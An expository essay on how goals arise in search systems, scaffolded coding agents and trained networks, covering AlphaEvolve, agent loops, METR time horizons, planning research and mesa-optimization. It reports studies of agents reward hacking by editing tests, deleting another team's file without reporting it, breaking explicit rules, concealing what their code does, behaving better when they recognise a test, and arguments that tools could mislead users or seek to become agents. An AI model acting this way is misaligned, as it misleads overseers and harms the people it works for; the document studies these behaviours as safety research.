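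In their experiments with different language models, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one on a fairly easy problem, but it still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Changing the model affected how well the system reached its goal but did not change the goal, because the evaluator defined it.

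The evaluator therefore has to be right. One of their example problems is to find a graph of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. The best solution has 175 connections. If a programmer forgot to penalize the loops of four, the search could split the points into two groups of 25 and connect every point in one group to every point in the other. This graph has 625 connections and no triangles, so it would get a far higher score, but it is full of the loops the programmer meant to exclude.

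By 2026 several groups had built systems of this kind. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites CodeEvolve, which is open source, and KernelFoundry, which speeds up programs for graphics processors. Engineers have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits and make language-model training more efficient. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), these systems work only in fields where a program can check the results. Even there, specifying the goal can take most of the effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours at most, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

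### Is the goal entirely in the search?

AlphaEvolve is close to the simplest case. The evaluator is ordinary, readable code, and the language model will write variations for whichever evaluator people supply. If the program kept a random variation instead of the best one, it would stop pursuing the goal, even though the model hadn't changed. The same is true of best-of-n sampling.

When the score comes from a learned model, what the search maximizes depends on what that model learned. The shop's program looks for subject lines that get a high estimate, which may not be the ones customers would open. Nobody can read the goal from the code, and retraining the scorer would change the goal without changing the search. AlphaGo has the same problem, since its search will favour a position that the value network overrates. The playouts were a partial check, because each one ended with a winner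 under the actual rules. AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and relied on the network's estimate unless a simulation reached the end of the game.

AlphaGo Zero is also the clearest exception to the claim that removing the search removes the goal. Without search, its network still plays at about the level of the first AlphaGo, because it learned to predict moves that a search had chosen for winning. The network may only be repeating what worked in training, or it may have learned to look ahead internally, and researchers can find out which only by examining its computation. Either way, removing its tendency to play winning moves would require retraining.

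The model that generates the outputs may also influence which one is selected. No scoring rule can select a kind of solution that the model never proposes. A sufficiently capable model could even write outputs designed to win the selection, which would mean it was pursuing an aim of its own. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that more capable ones might, and that the paper's formulas could then fail.

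## From text predictor to coding agent

AlphaGo's search generates many continuations and keeps the best. Programmers can also give a predictor a goal without comparing alternatives, by carrying out what it proposes and showing it the results. Coding agents, which write and repair software with little supervision, work this way. They descend from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 after training it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text.

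### The agent loop

GPT-3 could write a command for a computer but couldn't run it. If a user asked it to test a program, it would simply continue the text with plausible-looking test results. A scaffold stops the model once it has written a command, runs the command, and inserts the real result where the model would have invented one. The whole loop takes five steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available actions and the history so far.
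2. The model writes some text that ends in a proposed action.
3. The scaffold checks whether it may carry out that action, and does so.
4. It adds the action and the result to the history.
5. It returns to step 1, unless the model has declared the job finished or the scaffold has reached a limit on time or money.

Suppose an online shop displays ten products per page. A search that finds 95 products should produce ten pages, but the shop shows only nine, so customers never see the last five products. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix this.

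| Round | What the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Runs them and adds the failure to the history: for 95 products the program gave 9 pages, and the test expected 10 |
| 2 | Open the file that counts pages | Adds the file's text, which divides 95 by 10 and rounds down |
| 3 | Change the line so that it rounds up | Asks the programmer for permission, then saves the change |
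| 4 | Run the tests again | Runs them and adds the result: all passed |
| 5 | Report that the bug is fixed | Shows the report and stops |

In all five rounds, the model produces only text and the scaffold does everything else, but the scaffold contains no code about shops or page counts. The goal is the programmer's request, which the scaffold sends again in every round. If the change in round 3 had broken another part of the shop, the test results would have included a new failure, and the model would probably have proposed a different change. A model that answers only once can't adjust in this way, because it never receives the results of its first attempt.

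The model keeps nothing from one round to the next, so the history is its memory of the job. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once. When the history gets too long, the scaffold summarizes the older parts, or the model saves notes to a file and reads them later. If a summary leaves out an instruction, such as not to touch the payment code, that instruction stops affecting what the model does.

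To the model, a tool is a name and a short description in the prompt. With a few more lines of code, a programmer can let the model that fixed the page count also email customers. Every action goes through the scaffold, which can therefore block one. Many scaffolds let an agent read files freely but require a person's approval before it deletes anything or goes online, and some safety designs rely mainly on such checks. Others confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do little harm.

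A tool can also be another copy of the model. The first copy describes a subtask, and the scaffold starts a second loop with that description as its goal. The second copy therefore works toward a goal that no person wrote, and its only information about the original request is what the first copy passed on. When it finishes, its report goes back to the first copy as the tool's output.

### From the command line to Auto-GPT

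OpenAI first gave outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. Most accounts of such experiments were anecdotal, and the first careful comparison came two years later.

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between actions and written thoughts, such as that it has found the mug and now needs to wash it. They used PaLM, a Google model trained to predict text, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, they also tested examples with the thoughts removed.

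| Task | Actions only | Thoughts and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text-based simulation | 45% | 71% |
| Buying a product that matches a description | 30.1% | 40.0% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Answering questions with Wikipedia | 25.7% | 27.4% |

The household figures are for the best of several prompts. The thoughts helped because they became part of the history, where the model could read which parts of the goal it had finished. They had no direct effect on the simulated house. The gains were much larger for the chores and the shopping, which take many steps, than for looking things up. On the Wikipedia questions, PaLM did slightly better by reasoning from memory (29.4 per cent correct) than by using ReAct.

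Auto-GPT made the loop famous. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released it at the end of March 2023, two weeks after Jackson Greathouse Fall had begun carrying out GPT-4's business instructions by hand, and it automated Fall's part. A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly, with tools for searching the web, writing files and running code. By default it asked for approval before each step, but the user could turn that off. Within weeks the project had more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the field's early breakthroughs.

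Auto-GPT rarely finished anything difficult. Users reported that it repeated searches it had already done, divided jobs into more and more subtasks, and treated its own earlier mistakes as facts. Its actions stopped serving its goals, even though the scaffold sent those goals to GPT-4 at every step.

Long jobs were hard because a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of an error that ruins the job, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of error, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The chance of success falls below half after 14 steps at the higher error rate and after 69 at the lower one, so a model that makes a fifth as many errors can take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this formula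 predicts, but noticing them also takes a capable model.

### Changing the scaffold but not the model

In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested how much the scaffold contributes. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real problems from open-source software projects and changed only the code around the model.

| Scaffold around GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No loop: the model sees relevant files and writes one answer | 2.7% |
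| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| Loop with commands designed for a language model | 18.0% |

The special commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected any edit that would introduce a syntax error. Without that check, the figure fell from 18 to 15 per cent. A good scaffold therefore passed messages along and also caught errors before they could ruin later steps.

Members of the same group later built a much simpler scaffold to compare models. It had about 100 lines of code, and its only tool was the command line. In 2025, on a different set of 500 problems, GPT-4o solved about 22 per cent using this scaffold and the newer Claude Opus 4 solved about 68 per cent. Both ran in the same loop, so the difference came from the models.

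Even the contents of the history can change what an agent does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents could cheat by writing code that passed an automatic check without solving the problem. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. When they later got a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had only ever seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A scaffold that lets agents share their work can therefore spread behaviour that nobody requested.

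### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to do it, regardless of how long the AI takes. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
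| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week |

The first two figures are from emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which puts the early doubling time at about seven months, and the third is from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The pace has surprised even METR's staff. In January, Cotra had predicted that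 the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

The individual time horizons are rough estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR has changed its set of tasks. When it tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that tasks that take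 people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. Half of the attempts at that length fail, and reliable performance stops much earlier. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50 per cent. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

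### What the loop supplies and what the model supplies

After Auto-GPT, some alignment researchers expected most practical agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model for plans and criticism, while the model itself remained a tool. They were right that the scaffold's loop is necessary, because without it the model never receives the results of its actions and the coding agent can only suggest edits.

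The loop only delivers the results, though, and the model determines what happens next. Suppose that in round 3 of the bug example the file fails to save. The scaffold adds the error message to the history in the same way for any model. A weak model may propose the same edit ten times in a row. A strong one reads in the message that the file is locked, finds the program that locked it, closes that program, and tries again. By the causal test for agency, only the system with the strong model adapts to a change in what its actions do, even though both systems use the same scaffold code.

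Developers also stopped relying on models that had learned only to predict. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from 2021, learned to use a web browser partly by imitating recordings of people doing so. By 2025 OpenAI was training the model behind its coding agent, Codex, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, and the model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed. In such training, the reward comes from running the loop, and an action gets credit for success many rounds after it, as with YouTube's session reward. The resulting model is no longer a predictor in the strict sense, since its outputs were scored by their effects during training.

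This training can also teach a model to pass the check without doing the job. The agent can pass the shop's page-count test without fixing the bug by editing the test to expect nine pages, or by adding a line that returns ten whenever there are exactly 95 products. Researchers call this reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark built around these two tricks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests other shortcuts, including skipping a verification step and inferring the answer from information stored near the task.

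In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
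|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that each variant ran only five times, which leaves wide margins of error. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be explained that way.

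Gray Swan's summary of the test does not specify whether all 20 models ran in the same scaffold. If they didn't, differences in the surrounding code could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. For example, if each company's models had run in that company's own scaffold, models from the same company should have had similar rates, but the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The most likely explanation is that training has led the models to act differently when a shortcut is available.

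However, a model doesn't have one fixed rate of cheating. On a different benchmark, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR test in which the older Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. The tendency to cheat is a property of the model, but the task and the scaffold determine how often it has an opportunity.

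### Goals written in readable text

Some philosophers and safety researchers see scaffolded language models as good for safety, as Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A conventional reinforcement learner gets its goal from a numerical reward. The designers may specify the reward badly, the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward, and nobody can read the learned goal from the system's billions of parameters. With an agent like Auto-GPT, a person writes the goal in a sentence. The agent also writes its plans and memories in ordinary language, so a supervisor can read why it is doing something and change the goal by editing the text.

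This argument works well for the systems of 2023. In April of that year, an anonymous user set up an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Its written goals completely explained its behaviour, and anyone could have stopped it by changing them or closing the program.

But the written goal may not include everything that influences the model's behavior. If training has made a model likely to satisfy a test by any available means, that tendency will affect how it pursues every goal a user types. The text may also lead it to play a character with its own aims. The programmer who reported the missing page never asked the model to pass the test by any available means, so someone who read only the prompt would find nothing wrong.

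Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether explicit rules prevent this. It gave five models cybersecurity tasks with rules about which actions were allowed, and it did not prompt any of them to cheat. All five cheated anyway, as The Next Web reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers later asked the models about the forbidden shortcuts, the models called them wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it. The model had evidently processed the rule in its prompt, but something else had more influence on its next action.

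peralice's experiment separates the written goal from the model's own tendencies more cleanly. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a single line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The task was the same throughout, so the text of the goal cannot explain either the change or the difference between the two models. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the findings tentative, but they suggest that an agent's behaviour in tests may not represent its behaviour in ordinary use.

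An agent's explanations may be wrong too. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described some of its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which concealed what the code did. A supervisor who read only the description would have approved the code.

Readable text still helps people catch bad behaviour after it has begun. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived their users. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A conventional reinforcement learner that plays a game or steers a robot leaves no comparable record. This advantage depends on somebody reading the logs and on models continuing to do their important reasoning in text.

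A coding agent's goal is therefore partly in the setup around the model and partly in the model itself, and removing each part takes different steps. Deleting the programmer's request ends the work on the page count, and switching off the loop stops the model from acting at all. Neither changes the model's tendency to edit a test when that is the easiest way to make it pass. The model keeps that tendency if another programmer connects it to a new scaffold and asks for a different repair, and only further training could remove it.

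## Planning inside a single answer

A coding agent can adapt because its scaffold keeps sending it the results of its actions, but a system that only answers questions gets no feedback until its answer is complete. It could still plan by deciding early where the answer should end and choosing words that lead there. Researchers have looked for this kind of planning mainly in rhymed verse, where the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before it.

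### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

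To find out, they trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to be active for one recognizable concept. Then they traced which features contributed to the final word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at the line break made "green" a likely ending. The same change at any other token had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted other features active before comparisons such as "like a", and without them the comparison disappeared.

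The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. A line about a peaceful night became one about the path of a lone white rabbit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may have improvised the others, or the method may have missed the relevant features.

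Anthropic repeated the carrot experiment in 2026 on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a method that translates the model's internal activity into sentences and back. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the sentences and fed the corresponding change back into the model. This worked about half the time, and the new lines usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

These interventions are good evidence of planning. But because they changed the model's target and not the effects of its words, they don't test whether the model would write a different poem if readers were going to react differently.

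### Do other models plan?

Planning one word ahead is the easiest kind to demonstrate. A writer who is about to use "accountant" has to write "an" first. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models sentence openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely.

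The same models planned much less when they completed couplets. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if an internal representation causes the later word and also leads the model to write earlier words that suit it. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. However, the earlier words in the altered lines suited the new rhyme no better than those in the original lines did. The models seemed to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line, and the ending seemed to have little influence on how they started it.

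In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about planning from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line to steer the next line toward one of the rhymes. When steered toward "-ight", one model wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". The researchers then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill the gap. In every model, the remaining words still made the intended rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues call such planning universal, but a model that chose its rhyme two or three words from the end could also pass their test, because only the last word of the second line is deleted.

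A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. This worked well for the largest model in each of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. On ordinary text, the classifiers predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

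*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a planning site like Claude's in two small models, but this replication also turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. According to a correction that July, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt and had no effect at the line break.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B can complete the carrot couplet without planning. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", with no sign that it had chosen "habit" before reaching the last word. But it sometimes planned when writing short programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It wrote a comma partly because it was going to write that "1" eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature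 for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

The evidence is thinner for longer texts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and sorted the events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. They could predict the type of at least the next four events better from a model's internal activity than from how often each type occurred overall. But these predictions beat those made from the text alone only for the next event. For later events, the apparent foresight may just reflect what the story so far already made likely.

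So a model doesn't have to plan to write a competent couplet, though larger models in the same family tend to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may put little pressure on a model to plan, because the model predicts each word of a text that somebody else wrote. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the text supplies the correct word and the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

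### How gathering resources gets into a plan

Answering a request for the best plan requires comparing courses of action by what they would achieve. The system may make this comparison itself, or it may rely on comparisons that people made in the writing it learned from.

Suppose a health ministry asks for the plan most likely to eliminate a mosquito-borne disease from an island within five years. To succeed, the programme has to be effective and survive an election in the third year. If these are independent, the chance of success is the chance that the programme is effective multiplied by the chance that it survives the election.

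| Plan | Works if it runs for five years | Runs for five years | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Spray and hand out nets on the present budget | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| B. Raise more money first, then do the same on a larger scale | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| C. As B, with a contract that the next government can't cancel | 80% | 95% | 76% |

A program that sorts the plans by the last column recommends C. Plan C includes fundraising because money raises the first probability, and the contract because it raises the second, not because the program wants money or objects to elections. The same two steps would probably have helped if the ministry had asked how to build a railway. They are instrumental goals, useful for many different ends.

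Extra steps don't always improve a plan. If the fundraising delayed the spraying so long that plan B worked only 35 per cent of the time, its overall chance would fall to 26 per cent, below plan A's. Extra steps also add little when a goal is easy. If a simple plan succeeds with probability p, no additional step can add more than 1 − p, so a plan that already works 98 times in 100 can gain at most two percentage points from more money or power. The pressure to include such steps is therefore greatest for the hard problems on which people most want advice.

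A language model can arrive at plan B without comparing any probabilities, because people who write about public health often recommend raising money. Such imitation mostly reproduces the steps people usually take and the limits they usually respect. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring plan has no such limits unless somebody includes them in the score. For example, the ministry could require that any future government be able to end the programme, which would rule out plan C.

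### When the best plan is to let the system act

Stuart Armstrong extends this reasoning in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes effective use of whatever its owner controls, including a very capable AI if the owner has one. He therefore argues that for almost any goal, the best plan the tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. On the island, the system might track outbreaks and redirect the spraying teams faster than any official could. If this raised the chance that the programme works from 80 to 90 per cent, a fourth plan, in which the system runs plan C itself, would succeed 86 per cent of the time and rank first.

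The plan could be less explicit. Armstrong notes that it might involve copying the software into a different design, or simply getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, since the agent would not stop. The reply was that a program can suggest a plan that describes an agent and then stop. Another commenter expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier tools that had never behaved this way. Armstrong answered that his conclusion was certainly true in a toy setting and the real question was how far it generalized.

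The argument holds as a claim about rankings, provided that the system would do the job better than people and that the score leaves out the risks of letting it. It also sounds less exotic now that companies sell agents and a sensible plan may well recommend one. The word "want" in the title is stronger than the argument supports. Armstrong adds that the tool might mislead people about its plan, depending on how they had programmed its preferences. To do so, it would need a preference about what happens after it answers, which sorting a table doesn't require.

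### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2023 that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense, meaning that a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back toward it despite obstacles. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so Soares expects any system that completes them reliably to behave this way. He adds that the outcome it steers toward may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

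Agents now complete much longer tasks than they could then, and they do work around obstacles. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models broke explicit rules to complete their tasks, which fits the claim well. But in Gray Swan's comparison, some of the most capable models cheated least. So skill at overcoming obstacles doesn't determine what a system treats as an obstacle, and training can apparently teach a system not to work around some of them.

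Soares calls his claim almost a tautology, which makes it hard to deny but also limits what we can predict from it. In his sense, a chess program wants checkmate because it keeps finding ways to win whatever its opponent plays, but it doesn't want anything outside the game.

His argument also applies less directly to a system that gives one answer. The ministry's planner can write down what to do if the money runs out or the minister resigns, but it won't be there when either happens. Whoever carries out the plan has to notice the problem and steer back toward the goal.

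### Text, proofs and readers

A system can plan its text, a proof, or the effect of its answer on the reader. These kinds of planning differ in what would change the system's answer. In the rhyme experiments, Claude wrote a different line when researchers changed the word it had planned. A system that plans a proof would change its steps if the axioms changed. A system that plans its effect on a reader would change its answer if the reader were going to respond differently. Of the three, only this last kind of planning makes a system an agent with respect to people.

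The long mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 needed many subgoals. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a small example of how subgoals work. It starts by assuming that a finite list contains every prime, then multiplies them all together and adds one. The multiplication seems pointless until the next step, which shows that dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the number must have a prime factor that the list omits. The multiplication is instrumental, just as raising money is in plan B, but it provides only another line of the proof. If a program checks the result, persuading somebody or controlling a budget can't make an invalid proof valid.

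This holds for the proof but not necessarily for the process that finds it. More computing time makes a proof easier to find, so a system that could obtain more computers would have a use for them, though the proof itself doesn't give it access to any.

Models can also plan the text of a calculation without planning the calculation itself. A commenter on Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* noticed that Claude's faked reasoning resembles its rhyming, since it picks the final number first and then writes steps that lead there. In a genuine derivation, the steps determine the answer. A reader who wants to be convinced may not notice that the answer came first, but a proof checker will reject the steps if they don't follow.

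Some evidence suggests that models plan for whatever judges them. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a line of code rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When researchers changed its internal activity to represent a penalty for even numbers, it gave odd numbers more often. This is close to the causal test for agency, because changing the consequence the model represented also changed its output. However, the researchers describe the behaviour as brittle, and the judge in this experiment was very simple.

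*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes another way to look for such planning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal activity makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. In safety tests, they found the model representing "leverage" and "manipulation" when neither was explicit in its answer. This could be recognition rather than planning, since reading about blackmail can bring leverage to mind. The researchers got a stronger result by intervening. The model sometimes represented the situation as "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that it had not shown before, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing a test.

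The way developers score plans can lead a system to plan for its readers as well. The table above gives each plan's chance of success if somebody carries it out. Suppose that developers instead score each answer by whether the disease eventually disappears. The minister's approval then counts too. If she would approve plan B 95 per cent of the time but plan C only half the time, because she objects to binding the next government, the new scores are:

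| Answer | Succeeds if carried out | Minister approves | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Plan C, with the contract explained | 76% | 50% | 38% |
| Plan C, with the contract described as routine | 76% | 95% | 72% |

The misleading answer scores best. Under the first score, the wording of the plan made no difference, so the system had nothing to gain by hiding the contract. Yudkowsky's example of the patient works the same way. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the plan separately from its presentation and scoring the presentation only on accuracy.

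### Who checks the plan

A dangerous plan has no effect until somebody carries it out. The minister can protect the island by refusing to sign the contract, even if the system ranked its plans by a badly chosen score. An operator who promises to follow every instruction, as Jackson Greathouse Fall did with GPT-4, gives up much of this protection.

A careful reader can lose it too, if she can't judge what she reads. Suppose the best plan involves releasing genetically modified mosquitoes, and one of its 40 technical steps makes the release irreversible. The minister may understand every sentence without seeing what that step does. If she passes different parts to different contractors, each may find nothing wrong. A program can't check the plan line by line, as it could a proof, because whether a step is safe depends on what mosquitoes and people will do.

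She could ask independent biologists to explain the purpose of every step and reject any step they can't explain. This would also exclude some good plans, since a system that knows more than its readers will sometimes be right for reasons they can't follow. Refusing a plan that can't be reversed has a downside even when everyone understands the plan. In the first table, the ministry that insists on letting the next government cancel the programme has to choose plan B over plan C, which lowers its chance of eliminating the disease by 16 percentage points.

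## Planners found inside trained networks

AlphaGo Zero's network plays strong Go even without its search, which leaves open whether it looks ahead internally. Researchers have since examined similar networks for planners that nobody programmed. Such a planner would be stored in the network's parameters, so every copy of the network would include it, whereas an engineer can delete a search that runs outside the network.

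### How training could build an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

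Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If it produces a network that also runs a search, there are two optimizers. The inner one is an example of learned optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They stress that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a search algorithm, not a small agent inside the network.

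Developers specify only the outer objective, so the inner one can differ. Suppose they reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to red things will do as well in training as one that searches for routes to doors, but it will do worse in a maze where the doors are blue.

Training might favour a search over many memorized responses because situations vary. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs its own response, memorized responses get P/N bits each. Training can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

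(P − f(x))/N + x.

The search is worth building when N is greater than f(x)/x. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that a search worth 10 bits costs 200 to build:

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each, memorized responses | Bits for each, with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 170 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 |

A search can also be simpler than a stored list of moves. A short program that can solve any maze takes up less space than a list of every turn through a long maze, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

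Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce a search procedure. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partial search procedure may be useless, so those steps may never lead to a complete one. Search also takes time to run, which is a disadvantage if the network has to answer quickly. In 2019 all this was theory, and they expected inner optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems.

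### Look-ahead in a chess network

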